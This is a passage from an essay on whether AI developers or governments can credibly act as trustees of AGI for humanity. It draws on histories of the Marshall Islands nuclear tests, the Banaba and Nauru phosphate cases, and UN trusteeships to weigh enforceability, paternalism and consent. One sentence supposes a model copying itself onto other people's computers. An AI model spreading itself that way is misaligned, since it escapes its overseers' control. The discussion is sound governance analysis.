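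The Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986, ended those lawsuits. It made the Marshall Islands self-governing and gave the country American aid, while the United States kept control of its defence. Under a related settlement, the United States paid $150 million for all nuclear claims, "past, present and future", and the two governments closed American courts to the claimants. About 58% of Marshallese voters had approved the compact in 1983. But their government had negotiated it with the trustee that still ruled them, and the same deal granted self-government and ended the claims. If Ruth had offered Leo his inheritance on condition that he dropped his claims against her, a court would have examined the deal closely.

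The settlement also created a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, and the islanders argued that its fund would be too small. In 1988 a federal appeals court thought it was too early to tell. The tribunal later awarded more than $90 million to about 2,000 people for illnesses, and roughly $2.2 billion to four atolls for lost land, clean-up and hardship:

- Enewetak: about $325 million
- Bikini: about $563 million
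- Utirik: about $307 million
- Rongelap: about $1 billion

The tribunal had about $46 million for awards, plus whatever the fund could earn. Bikini and Enewetak received less than 1% of what the tribunal said they were owed, and Utirik and Rongelap received nothing for their land. When Bikini and Enewetak went back to court, the same appeals court held in 2009 that the settlement had taken away its power to hear them. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2010. The settlement lets the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more if new injuries make it "manifestly inadequate", but Congress does not have to agree. The Marshall Islands asked in 2000, and the Bush administration advised that the country had no legal case.

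The renewed compact that Congress approved in 2024 provides about $2.3 billion over twenty years, including some $700 million for a trust fund that can help the nuclear-affected atolls, among other needs. The US government still treats the 1986 settlement as final, and in 2026 the tribunal's land awards remain almost entirely unpaid. In July 2025 Congress renewed a separate compensation scheme for Americans harmed by nuclear testing. American servicemen who took part in the Bikini tests and later developed one of the listed cancers can claim $100,000 under this scheme, which does not cover the Marshallese who were on Rongelap.

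### From islands to AGI

The United States could do all this without openly breaking the trust because it had written its security interest into the agreement, voted on complaints about how it used that interest, and could veto any stronger response. It also had sympathetic partners on the Council, who had their own reasons not to strengthen outside control.

A government that led in AGI could ask for very similar terms. It might promise to share the benefits and submit to an international body, but insist on a veto and exempt anything it classified as a security matter. Because nearly all of the most powerful systems would have military uses, the exemption could cover most of what outsiders wanted to supervise. Companies can create a milder form of this problem, as OpenAI did with its overlapping boards.

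Bravo also shows the risk of relying on the holder's technical judgement. Its designers were among the best physicists in the world, yet they predicted less than half of its actual yield. AI developers, too, are often surprised by what their systems can do.

The comparison with AGI is limited because the United States held the islands in trust, not the bomb. It tested the bomb on Marshallese land, and the Marshallese were beneficiaries of the technology only in a much looser sense. They were also few and far away, so Americans could support the tests without running much of the risk. By contrast, an AGI disaster could easily reach the developer's own citizens, who would have votes and a strong reason to object. Their votes would offer the least protection against harms that fell mainly on foreigners.

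The American case for testing may also have been right. If the tests strengthened deterrence and helped to prevent a third world war, the Marshallese benefited along with everyone else. But this would justify at most the tests, not the decades of delay in paying for the damage. If the whole world benefited, the United States, or the world, had even more reason to compensate the few thousand people the tests harmed.

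## Banaba and Nauru: two phosphate islands go to court

No court ever decided whether the United States had violated its trusteeship of the Marshall Islands. The people of two other Pacific islands, Banaba and Nauru, got further in court against the governments that had ruled them. The two islands lie just south of the equator, about 160 miles apart, and most of their land was high-grade phosphate, which farmers in Australia and New Zealand needed for fertiliser.

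The islands came under different laws because they happened to fall on opposite sides of a line that British and German negotiators drew in 1886 to divide up this part of the Pacific. The negotiators had probably never heard of either island, as H. E. Maude explained in his foreword to *Nauru* (Viviani, 1970). Banaba, which the British called Ocean Island, was on the British side and in 1916 became part of an ordinary colony, the Gilbert and Ellice Islands. Nauru went to Germany, then became a League of Nations mandate and, in 1947, a UN trust territory.

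### Phosphate at cost price

In 1920 Britain, Australia and New Zealand bought out the company that mined both islands. They gave the business to three British Phosphate Commissioners, one for each government. The Commissioners had to supply those three countries first, at a price close to cost, according to the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992). They held any surplus from sales to other buyers "in trust for the three Governments", not for the islanders.

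The governments that ruled the islanders were therefore also buying the islanders' phosphate cheaply for their own farmers. If Leo had inherited an orchard and Ruth had sold all his apples to her own café for roughly what it cost to pick them, he could have made her pay the difference between that price and what the apples were worth.

Sir Bernard Braine, an MP who campaigned for the Banabans, gave Parliament figures for the late 1920s (Hansard 1979). The resident commissioner, the British official in charge of Banaba, offered the islanders a total of 11¾ old pence a ton for their phosphate and told them that a higher payment would make it uncompetitive. Australia paid 150 pence a ton less than the nearest equivalent supplier charged, a discount almost thirteen times what the Banabans would receive.

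On Nauru, the islanders' royalties were worth 0.3% of the value of the exported phosphate in 1922, 5.1% in 1939 and an average of about 6% between 1948 and 1965. These figures come from the Republic of Nauru's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989). They overstate the islanders' share, because they measure the royalties against the Commissioners' own low prices. Nauru, which was preparing to sue, provisionally estimated its total loss from underpricing at about A$335 million, using the price of similar phosphate from French Polynesia as a guide.

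The three governments did not hide the general policy. The newspaper report *British Phosphates* records that in 1936 the chairman of a New Zealand fertiliser company told his shareholders that the Commissioners' fixed policy was to supply the three countries at cost. When the UN Trusteeship Council asked for detailed figures in the 1950s, Australia answered that comparing prices was "irrelevant" because the Commissioners were not trying to make a profit. This was a poor answer, because an organisation that makes no profit can still take a great deal from its beneficiaries by passing the gains to its customers.

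The two islands make a rough natural experiment in UN supervision, because the Trusteeship Council oversaw Nauru but not Banaba. Maude wrote that around the end of the First World War, Nauruans received a penny a ton and Banabans a shilling, twelve times as much. By 1967 the Nauruans received A$4.50 a ton and the Banabans 70 cents, while more than A$3.50 a ton of Banaba's phosphate money went to the government of the Gilbert and Ellice Islands. Maude gave the Council much of the credit for the Nauruans' gains. The Nauruans also had an unusually able leader, Hammer DeRoburt, and good economic advisers, while the Banabans were negotiating from Fiji, 1,400 miles from their mine. The Banabans' share of the proceeds rose from 15% to half only in 1973, according to *Macdonald's summaries of transcripts*.

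### *Tito v Waddell*

Japanese troops occupied Banaba in 1942 and removed most of its people. After the war Britain settled the survivors on Rabi, a Fijian island it had bought for them with their own phosphate royalties. By the 1970s the Commissioners had mined about three-quarters of Banaba, and little remained except bare rock pinnacles. Rotan Tito, a landowner, and the Banabans' council sued the Crown in London. They wanted £21 million in extra royalties, according to The Economist's *Banaba* (1976).

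*Banabans fail* (The Times, 1976) describes the two deals that the Banabans mainly complained about. In 1931 the colony compulsorily took 150 acres. Its resident commissioner then leased the mining rights to the Phosphate Commissioners and set the royalty himself. The Banabans argued that the Crown was on both sides of this deal, so it had a conflict of interest and should make up the difference between the royalty it paid and a proper one. In 1947 they agreed to let another 671 acres, more than two-fifths of the island, be mined for lump sums and a fixed royalty. They argued that the Crown, as their fiduciary, should have told them that the phosphate was selling below its true value, and made sure they had independent advice or a full commercial price.

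The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, heard the case for 206 days, visited the island, and ruled against the Banabans on both deals. The colony's legislation said that an official would hold certain payments "on trust" for them, but he thought the word could mean two things. A trust "in the lower sense" is the ordinary kind, like Leo's, which a court will enforce, while one "in the higher sense" is a duty of government. Megarry took these labels from an 1882 case about treasure that British forces had captured in India. Queen Victoria had granted it to a minister "in trust" for the troops, and the judges held that the troops could not enforce the grant as a trust.

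Megarry looked at the legislation as a whole to decide which kind the Banabans had. He concluded that it told colonial officials how to govern and did not make them trustees of private property. He held that a statutory duty does not generally make an official a fiduciary. The duty also belonged to the colony's government, not the government of the United Kingdom, though both acted in the name of the Crown. The 1947 agreement helped the Banabans even less, because it was a contract between the landowners and the Commissioners.

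It is reasonable to treat a colony's government differently from Ruth, because the government has to look after all the colony's people. In 1977 the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, said that Gilbert Islanders had on average less than a quarter of the Banabans' income. A duty of undivided loyalty to the Banabans would have made it hard to spend phosphate money on their poorer neighbours. But this does not explain why the benefit should have gone to Australian farmers, who were not the colony's people.

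Megarry reached his conclusion "with some reluctance", according to the newspaper report *Banabans win*. In 1947 the Banabans had been on Rabi for less than 18 months, many had been ill, and they were about to sign away nearly all their remaining workable phosphate. The colonial high commissioner still forbade the official looking after them to help with the negotiations. Megarry did not see how this could "possibly be called good government", or proper trusteeship even in the higher sense. He found that the trustee had failed in its duty but that he could do nothing about it.

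The Banabans did win on replanting. In 1913 the original mining company had agreed to replant worked-out land, wherever possible, with coconuts and other food-bearing trees. Megarry held that the Phosphate Commissioners had inherited this promise and owed the landowners damages for breaking it. The claim covered at most a sixth of the island, and the Commissioners eventually settled it for A$1.25 million. The promise helped the Banabans more in court than the Crown's trusteeship did, because it was an ordinary contract with terms that a judge could apply.

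In May 1977 the three governments offered the Banabans another A$10 million without admitting liability, on condition that they did not appeal against the judgment for the Crown. Owen insisted that this was "not compensation" but money to secure their future (Hansard, 1977). The money came from a phosphate fund of about A$23 million that would otherwise have gone to the three treasuries. Braine thought it was about a fifth of what the Banabans would have earned if they had received proper advice in 1947. By July 1979 they had agreed to accept it, subject to legal formalities. That month Banaba became part of the new state of Kiribati, against the Banabans' wishes.

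### *Nauru v Australia*

Nauru's trusteeship agreement was a treaty with definite terms. It named Australia, Britain and New Zealand as the joint administering authority, but left the governing to Australia. The three countries had to safeguard the inhabitants' interests, "both present and future", which is hard to reconcile with digging up most of an island of about nine square miles. Mining left limestone pinnacles between 5 and 15 metres high, on land where nobody could farm or build.

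In 1966 the General Assembly recommended that the three governments restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved". The Nauruans mentioned an estimate of A$91 million that year, but the governments did not accept responsibility. During the 1967 independence negotiations, the governments tried to get the Nauruans to drop the claim. DeRoburt refused. He accepted that Nauru should restore any land mined after 1 July 1967, since it would now receive the proceeds, but he wanted the governments to pay to restore the third or so that the Commissioners had already mined. That November he told the Trusteeship Council that Nauru would keep seeking "a just settlement".

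Nauru became independent in January 1968 and sued Australia at the World Court in 1989. Australia argued that only the UN could judge how Australia had run the trust. The General Assembly had ended the trust in 1967 without recording any breach, which Australia said gave it "a complete discharge". This was like a trustee telling a ward who has turned eighteen that he can no longer ask what happened to his money.

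The judges rejected this argument by twelve votes to one, according to the Court's summary, *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992). They pointed out that everyone at the UN had known about the dispute when the trust ended, so the General Assembly's resolution could not have settled it. The ruling was narrow, because the judges said a claim brought after a trust had ended might be open to question and chose not to decide the general point. If DeRoburt had kept quiet in 1967 to get independence more smoothly, Australia would have had a much better argument.

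Australia also objected that Nauru had waited too long. International law sets no fixed deadline, and the judges thought Nauru had raised the matter often enough since 1968. (Elon Musk's claim against OpenAI failed because he missed a three-year deadline.) Australia argued that the Court could not judge it without also judging Britain and New Zealand, which were not parties. The judges rejected this by nine votes to four. But they dismissed Nauru's claim to some of the Phosphate Commissioners' overseas assets because Nauru had added it too late.

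The 1992 judgment decided only that the case could go ahead. The two countries settled before the judges could consider whether Australia had broken the trust. In the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (Pacific Islands Treaty Series, 1993), Australia promised A$107 million, with A$57 million due by August 1994 and the rest over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. Australia still denied any responsibility for the land, and Nauru gave up all further claims against all three governments. Britain then gave Australia £5.74 million towards the cost, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1994), and New Zealand gave A$12 million. The settlement was much larger than the Banabans', but in real terms it was worth far less than the A$91 million estimated in 1966, because prices had risen several times over.

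### Why Nauru could sue

Only states can bring cases to the World Court, and by 1989 Nauru was a state. Statehood alone would not have helped the Banabans, because their island had never been a mandate or a trust territory and they had no trusteeship agreement to enforce. Even a state with an agreement to invoke could be turned away, as Ethiopia and Liberia were in 1966 because they had no legal right of their own in how South Africa treated the people of its mandate. Nauru, however, was complaining about its own land. It also needed Australia's consent, which Australia had given in 1975 by accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with other states that did the same.

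The Nauruans could therefore take their trustee to the World Court only after the trusteeship ended. Until then they could only petition the UN. A trustee that never gives up control would never face a case like Nauru's. Humanity cannot become independent and join the World Court, so it could not use the same route against a state that held AGI.

### When a government does owe a fiduciary duty

In *Guerin v The Queen* (1984), Canada's Supreme Court did hold a government to a fiduciary duty. The Musqueam, an Indigenous people, had a valuable reserve in Vancouver. Canadian law did not let them lease it directly to outsiders, so in 1957 they surrendered 162 acres to the Crown to lease to a golf club on terms that officials had discussed with them. The officials then agreed to much worse terms without going back to the Musqueam, who did not get a copy of the lease until 1970. The Supreme Court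 restored an award of C$10 million.

Brian Dickson, who wrote for four of the eight judges, discussed Megarry's decision and accepted that governments are not usually fiduciaries when they carry out public duties. But he thought the Musqueam's case was different because their interest in the land existed before any statute or promise by the Crown. The law required them to deal through the Crown, which had wide discretion over that interest. Three other judges found an actual trust.

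The Banabans had also owned their land before the British arrived, so the two cases differ less clearly than this suggests. A judge who thought like Dickson might have been more sympathetic to them. But the Crown had taken the Musqueam's land specifically to lease it for their benefit, and a court could compare the lease they got with the one they had agreed to. The Banabans were asking a judge to work out what a fair royalty would have been and weigh it against the needs of the rest of the colony.

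Calling oneself a trustee therefore creates an enforceable duty only under three conditions. First, the words must show an intention to take on a legal obligation. The word "trust" is not conclusive, a point on which New Zealand's Court of Appeal later cited Megarry's decision, as vLex's *Tito v Waddell (No. 2)* notes. The word is also not essential, since Dickson found a fiduciary duty without finding a trust. Second, the beneficiaries must have a legal interest in something definite, such as land or money. Third, a court must be able to hear the complaint and have power over the trustee.

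A government that promised to hold AGI for humanity would probably be a trustee only in Megarry's higher sense. The wording of OpenAI's Charter is stronger than that of the Banaban legislation, but the public had no earlier claim to the models comparable to the Musqueam's claim to their land. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds definite property, its special share, but humanity cannot enforce the trust in court.

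## The objection that trusteeship is paternalism

Even if a court could enforce a promise to hold AGI for humanity, the trustee would still decide what was good for people who had never chosen that trustee. Critics call this paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing people's choices for what someone else considers their good. An AI company would mostly bypass people's choices, since it would make decisions on behalf of people like the Malawian schoolteacher without asking them.

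The charge of paternalism covers several complaints. A trustee may misunderstand what people need, or favour itself, and it could answer those complaints by doing a better job. But a trustee that did neither might still wrong people by ruling them without their consent, and might go on doing so indefinitely by finding that they were not yet ready to rule themselves.

### Misjudgement and self-interest

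British officials in Tanganyika counted acres, laid a water pipe and concluded that the Meru would do well at Kingori, but almost no Meru agreed. W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist who helped to organise the early Pan-African congresses, had explained this kind of failure thirty years earlier in *Darkwater* (1920). He argued that rulers never know enough to govern people who have no say, because only those who live under a policy know at first hand what it does to them. He applied the argument to women and workers as well as to Black Americans.

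An AGI trustee could reply that it would know far more than a colonial official did. A company with hundreds of millions of users learns a lot about what they want, and an AGI could in principle interview everyone on Earth. This would help where the trustee would otherwise be ignorant, but less where people want incompatible things. A schoolteacher may want to keep her job while her pupils' parents want a free AI tutor, and a trustee that had interviewed all of them would still have to decide whose wishes counted for more.

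Self-interest makes such decisions worse. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill warned that rulers are always in danger of overlooking the interests of people who have no vote. He knew this kind of rule from experience, having worked for the East India Company for 35 years and drafted its defence when Parliament moved to take India away from it. A year later, in *On Liberty*, he defended ruling "barbarians" despotically. He was probably sincere, but working for the company may have made it easier for him to believe in its rule.

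Both of these complaints are about results. A well-informed trustee with no money at stake would answer much of them, at least in principle.

### Ruled well and still wronged

Suppose Ruth refused to hand over Leo's money when he turned eighteen and invested it brilliantly until he was forty. Leo would be much richer, but he would still have good reason to complain, because he had the right to decide what to do with it.

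Kant similarly argued in *Theory and Practice* (1793) that a ruler who treated his subjects as a father treats his children would be running "the greatest conceivable despotism", however kind he was. People disagree about what happiness is, so he thought nobody may force their own idea of it on others, and each person may seek it in their own way as long as they leave others the same freedom. Kant did not apply this consistently, since he denied the vote to women, servants, shop assistants and barbers. The law would still protect them as "co-beneficiaries", which is roughly what an AGI trustee offers humanity.

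The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that you are unfree if someone can interfere in your life as they please, even if they never do. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across many fields, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent one with a limited role in government would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. A central bank also knows more than the politicians who supervise it, but they can see whether inflation is on target and replace the governor if it isn't. Rost argues that if the gap in ability is wide enough, publishing information, answering questions and imposing penalties would all fail together, because each depends on supervisors who can judge for themselves. A company that controlled a superintelligence might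 be similarly far ahead of everyone else.

Fiduciary theorists such as Criddle and Fox-Decent could answer that consent is not always necessary, since Leo never chose Ruth either. Rost accepts that fiduciary theory does not require consent, but points out that it requires the arrangement to remain revocable. If nobody could take AGI away from its trustee, the theory would not justify the trustee's position.

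Being more competent than other people doesn't give someone the right to decide for them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know more may therefore give orders. A structural engineer may know best whether a bridge will hold, but the town still decides whether to build it. Likewise, Anthropic's founders may be "distinctly equipped" to judge a model's risks without having any special right to decide what the world does with it.

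In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill himself imagined the extreme case, in which a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" managed everything for a passive people. He objected that the people would have no voice in their own destiny, and thought that those who never make decisions gradually lose the ability to make them.

The political theorist William Bain has made this objection to modern trusteeship. In the 1990s the United Nations took over much of the government of Kosovo and East Timor. Lang (2004), reviewing Bain's book *Between Anarchy and Society*, reported his view that this was trusteeship under the softer name "peace building". *In praise of folly* (Bain 2006) argued that supporters of such administrations try to uphold human rights by suspending one of the principles those rights contain, that nobody should be coerced without their consent.

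East Timor is a hard case for Bain. Nearly 79% of its voters chose independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias then destroyed much of the territory. The UN governed with full powers for about two and a half years, then left. Timorese leaders complained that it often ignored them, but the arrangement followed a vote, responded to a real collapse and ended quickly. An AGI trustee that relied on this precedent would need something like that vote.

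Someone who judges policies only by their results may not be persuaded by these arguments. If an uninvited trustee prevented a war that would have killed a hundred million people, few of us would wish it hadn't. That seems right, but it shows only that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong, not that the trustee has general permission to rule. Most decisions about AI will not prevent a war.

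### Who decides when people are ready?

Mill's main principle in *On Liberty* was that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for the person's own good. He made exceptions for children and for societies he considered backward. He wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. The exception would end once people could improve through free discussion. But Mill named nobody except the despot to judge when that had happened, and a despot could delay it by banning free discussion.

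Du Bois had once accepted a version of this. At the end of the First World War he proposed international rule for Germany's African colonies, and conceded that self-determination could not wholly apply to "semi-civilized peoples". But in *Darkwater* he reversed the usual order, writing that "political control is the cause of popular education". People learn to govern by governing, so requiring them to learn first may exclude them permanently. In 1945, in *Color and Democracy*, he criticised the plans for the United Nations because they left hundreds of millions of colonial subjects without representation.

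Kwame Nkrumah argued that a people, not their trustee, should judge when they are ready for independence. In July 1953, as prime minister of the Gold Coast, he asked its legislature to demand independence from Britain. He asked those who doubted that the country was prepared, "who but a people themselves can say when they are prepared?"

In December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted much the same position by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and the United States. The *1960 Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, also known as Resolution 1514, declared that a lack of schooling, wealth or political experience should never be "a pretext for delaying independence". The League of Nations had founded its mandates forty years earlier on the opposite idea, that a people's lack of preparation could justify delaying independence.

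After independence, Nkrumah imprisoned opponents without trial and in 1964 made Ghana a one-party state. The army overthrew him two years later. The problem was that Ghanaians could no longer vote their ruler out. They could not do so under Britain either, which weakens the argument defenders of empire could make that Ghana had not been ready for independence.

AI companies already judge whether the public is ready for a technology. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution was sensible, but OpenAI both chose the standard for release and decided whether it had been met. With AGI, a judgement that people are not ready could also become self-fulfilling. If people left more decisions to AI because it decided better than they did,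 they would get less practice at making decisions, and the trustee could cite their lack of practice as a reason to keep control.

### What the defence of guardianship can justify

The comparison with children does very little to justify an AGI trustee for living adults. Almost nobody objects to Ruth managing £50,000 for Leo, because an eight-year-old can't look after that much money and it would be cruel to let him try. But Leo's incapacity ends at an age that Ruth doesn't choose, and adults who know nothing about AI are in a different position from children. A patient who knows no surgery may still refuse an operation. The surgeon's superior knowledge obliges her to explain the operation to him, but doesn't entitle her to perform it without his consent.

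Trusteeship is easier to justify for future people, because they cannot appoint a trustee or complain about one, and only people alive now can act for them. But they also can't choose between rival trustees. A developer who hurries so that they will inherit cures and one who waits so that they will exist at all can both claim to speak for them. Their inability to object is a good reason to avoid irreversible decisions, but not to bypass living people, who can speak for themselves.

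Emergencies can justify acting without permission, as they did for the passenger who took the wheel of the bus. If a company found that its model was copying itself onto other people's computers, it should shut the model down without asking the public first. The Romans gave a dictator sweeping powers in a crisis, but for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with an invasion and resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that the limit depended on a community that could enforce it, and that emergency powers in the twentieth century tended to grow and persist. The race to build AGI is also much slower than a bus crash. OpenAI began work in 2015, so there has been time to ask people what they think.

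The best defence is that control protects third parties, and so isn't paternalism. Taking the keys from a drunk driver protects pedestrians, so it would be justified even if the driver were happy to risk his own life. A company that refuses to give its model's weights to a terrorist group is protecting the group's potential victims, which Mill's harm principle clearly allows.

But Mill's principle applies to the company as well. If building AGI puts other people at risk, they have a reason to restrain whoever is building it, even if the builder means well. Protecting third parties is thus a strong argument for keeping dangerous weights secure and letting governments regulate AI companies, but it doesn't show that the company holding the weights should also be in charge of everybody's future.

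### Withholding a danger and allocating its benefits

Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the last known stocks of live smallpox virus under the supervision of the World Health Organization. They withhold the virus from everyone else, and most people are glad they do. Few people would say this entitles the laboratories to decide which countries get vaccines, what the vaccines cost or how hospitals should treat their patients.

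The consultants who planned the international control of atomic energy in 1946 made a similar distinction. Their international authority would run the dangerous activities, such as producing bomb material, while countries could carry out safer ones, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. They overestimated how easily the two could be separated, because they thought plutonium could be treated to make it much harder to use in bombs.

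The benefits and dangers of AGI will probably be even harder to separate. The same weights might help one scientist to design a vaccine and another to design a virus, so whoever withholds them to prevent the virus will also control access to the vaccine. The case for preventing the harm does not justify that power over the benefits.

Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in an epidemic, and specialists can judge better than most of us which AI models would make one more likely. That is a fairly good case for letting them restrict those models. People disagree much more about the benefits, such as whether the first gains should go to patients, taxpayers or shareholders, and whether Malawi's education ministry should use AI to help its teachers or to replace them. A virologist has no special knowledge of these questions, and Kant's objection to forcing one idea of happiness on everybody applies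 to them in full. A company could refuse to help anyone make a virus and still leave decisions about prices, profits and the pace of change in schools to others.

Withholding superintelligence may not require a trustee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. If the treaty worked, there would be no superintelligence for a trustee to control. The paper acknowledges that the world would lose some benefits and that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though it argues that this risk is smaller than on the present course.

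Some researchers think such restraint would leave AGI to worse people. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that well-meaning developers should not hold back too much, because well-funded rivals with less benign aims will continue anyway. It compares their dilemma to that of the American scientists who built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but stresses that AGI, unlike the bomb, could be hugely beneficial.

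The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building one. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the German effort had failed, he left the Manhattan Project. His colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan after Germany had surrendered. A dangerous rival can be a good reason to start building a bomb or an AGI, but somebody has to keep checking that the rival still exists. At most, the rival would justify having an AGI as a counterweight, not using it to decide how everyone else should live.

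### The charge of a civilising mission

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. She says they take writers' and artists' work and other resources that are not theirs, rely on badly paid labour in poorer countries, and justify this by promising progress for humanity. She acknowledges that they have not matched the violence of the old empires.

Parts of this comparison fit better than others. Nobody has to use Claude, and no AI company has sent marines to hunt its critics, as New Zealand did in Samoa. The exploitation of workers is serious, but many industries exploit workers without claiming to be anyone's trustee. The closest resemblance is in the promise of progress. Like the League's "advanced nations", the companies decided what progress would be, appointed themselves to deliver it, and described the people who would have to live with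 the results as its beneficiaries. Anghie complained that under the mandates those considered advanced still judged everyone else, and that complaint applies to the AI companies with little change.

OpenAI once seemed to recognize this problem. In 2016 Altman said it was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public what it wants. This is slightly overstated, because in 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an experimental model. But it asked them how the model should behave, not whether to build it, and OpenAI has never created the elected board.

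### Does superintelligence need humanity's consent?

One reply is that people have already consented by using AI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected this argument in *Objection 1* (2024) because consent normally means informed consent, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't cover people who don't use AI but will have to live with it. Samuel appealed to an old legal maxim that what touches all should be decided by all.

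In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people had signed by the time Rost wrote. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre as saying that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, and people found it unacceptable.

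But the institute had polled only Americans. 64% of them thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, although someone could want both regulation and a race. The poll is good evidence that AI companies lack the American public's support, but not of what humanity thinks. Critics who accuse the companies of speaking for everyone did the same when they generalized from Americans to humanity.

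Asking everyone would not produce unanimity. If each of eight billion people had a veto, a single person could block a vaccine. Kant saw this problem within a single country, and thought that people need to agree unanimously only on a procedure, such as majority voting. Humanity has not agreed on such a procedure for AI. Kant also proposed testing laws that nobody has voted on by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to them. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes this test even if people hate it, but one that burdens some landowners and exempts others in the same position does not.

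By this standard, a rule that nobody may run a dangerous model until it passes certain safety tests might be acceptable if it also bound the company that built the model. A rule that gave one company permanent control of AGI would almost certainly fail. But the test is better at ruling out arrangements than at authorising them. Kant thought a law could be just even if the people would probably refuse it when asked, and a trustee who may rely on hypothetical consent will usually conclude that it has it.

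A better reply from supporters of AGI is that not building it also imposes a choice on people. Someone dying of a disease that AGI might cure has not consented to wait, and won't be alive to benefit from a later cure. Those who favour a ban should admit this harm, as the treaty proposal does. But people generally need a stronger justification for exposing others to a new danger than for failing to provide a new benefit. A man who keeps explosives in his cellar owes his neighbours an explanation that he wouldn't owe them for declining to become a doctor. People can also end a pause if they change their minds, but they might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence that nobody controls.

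So the builder has more to justify, but critics who want to ban superintelligence face the paternalism objection too. A few powerful governments would probably have to enforce the ban on billions of people who had no part in making it, and those governments would also be claiming to act as humanity's trustees.

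## What would make a trustee's claim credible

A company that built superintelligence and a group of governments that banned it would both be asking billions of strangers to believe that they will use their power well. Those strangers need a reason that would survive a new chief executive, a war or a very large temptation. Earlier trustees gave quite different answers to the seven questions:

| Trustee | Who appointed it? | What it holds or held | For whom | Main conflict of interest | Reports to | Who can get a remedy | How it ends |
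|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's founders, then its own directors | Power to choose the company's directors | All of humanity | Owns 22.5% of the company it supervises | The public, yearly; two state attorneys general | Mainly the attorneys general | No set end |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's board, then its own trustees | One share that elects three of seven directors | A purpose that balances investors, affected people and the public benefit | No financial stake, but relies on the company for information | Nobody outside the company | The company and large stockholders | No set end; stockholders can change it |
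| United States, atomic bomb | Itself | The bomb and the knowledge of how to make it | "Mankind" | American security | Congress | American voters | Soviet bomb, 1949 |
| South Africa, South West Africa | Allied powers and the League | A territory | Its inhabitants | Wanted to annex it | The League, then nobody after 1949 | Other states, but only over missionaries | Independence, 1990 |
| Britain, Tanganyika | Already in charge; the UN approved | A territory | Its inhabitants | Settlers wanted land | Trusteeship Council | Nobody; petitioners could get a hearing | Independence, 1961 |
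| Italy, Somaliland | UN General Assembly | A territory | Its inhabitants | Former colonial ruler | Trusteeship Council, with UN advisers on the spot | Nobody; petitioners could get a hearing | Fixed date, 1960 |
| United States, Pacific Islands | Wrote its own terms; the Security Council approved | Islands | The islanders | Nuclear tests | Trusteeship Council, except on closed areas | Islanders, until the 1986 settlement shut the courts | Self-government, 1986–1994 |
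| Australia, Nauru | The League, then the UN | An island and its phosphate | The Nauruans | Cheap fertiliser for its own farmers | Trusteeship Council | Nauru, once it was a state | Independence, 1968 |
| Britain, Banaba | Itself, as colonial ruler | An island and its phosphate | The Banabans | Cheap fertiliser for its partners | No international body | Islanders, but only on a contract | Became part of Kiribati, 1979 |

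Most of these trustees had to report to somebody, but far fewer faced anyone who could order a remedy. That lack of enforcement explains more of their conduct than the wording of their duties does.

Trustees such as Italy and OpenAI made concessions when they needed someone's permission. Courts also helped when they had something specific to apply, such as the Banabans' contract for replanting trees, Nauru's trusteeship agreement, or the environmental law that stopped the US Air Force on Enewetak.

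The safeguards that had no practical effect were mostly the grander ones. South Africa's duty to promote its subjects' well-being "to the utmost" did nothing to stop apartheid. The Samoans, the Meru and the Marshallese could use petitions to describe what was happening to them, but the bodies that read the petitions could only recommend changes, and colonial powers had strong influence in those bodies. Reports and hearings had some effect. Fear of UN criticism helped keep later nuclear tests out of the Marshall Islands, and Nauru could show 25 years later that everyone at the UN had known about its claim. But publicity worked slowly, and usually through someone who had power of their own.

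Nine cases can't prove much, especially because trustees who behave well leave fewer lawsuits and petitions. Luck also mattered, as when New Zealand's 1935 election brought the Samoans relief.

### When betrayal pays

Suppose a trustee cares only about itself. It will still keep its promise if

**p × L > G**

Here p is the probability that others catch the trustee breaking its promise and punish it, L is what it would lose from the punishment, and G is what it would gain by breaking the promise. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of reasoning famous in 1968, when he applied it to crime.

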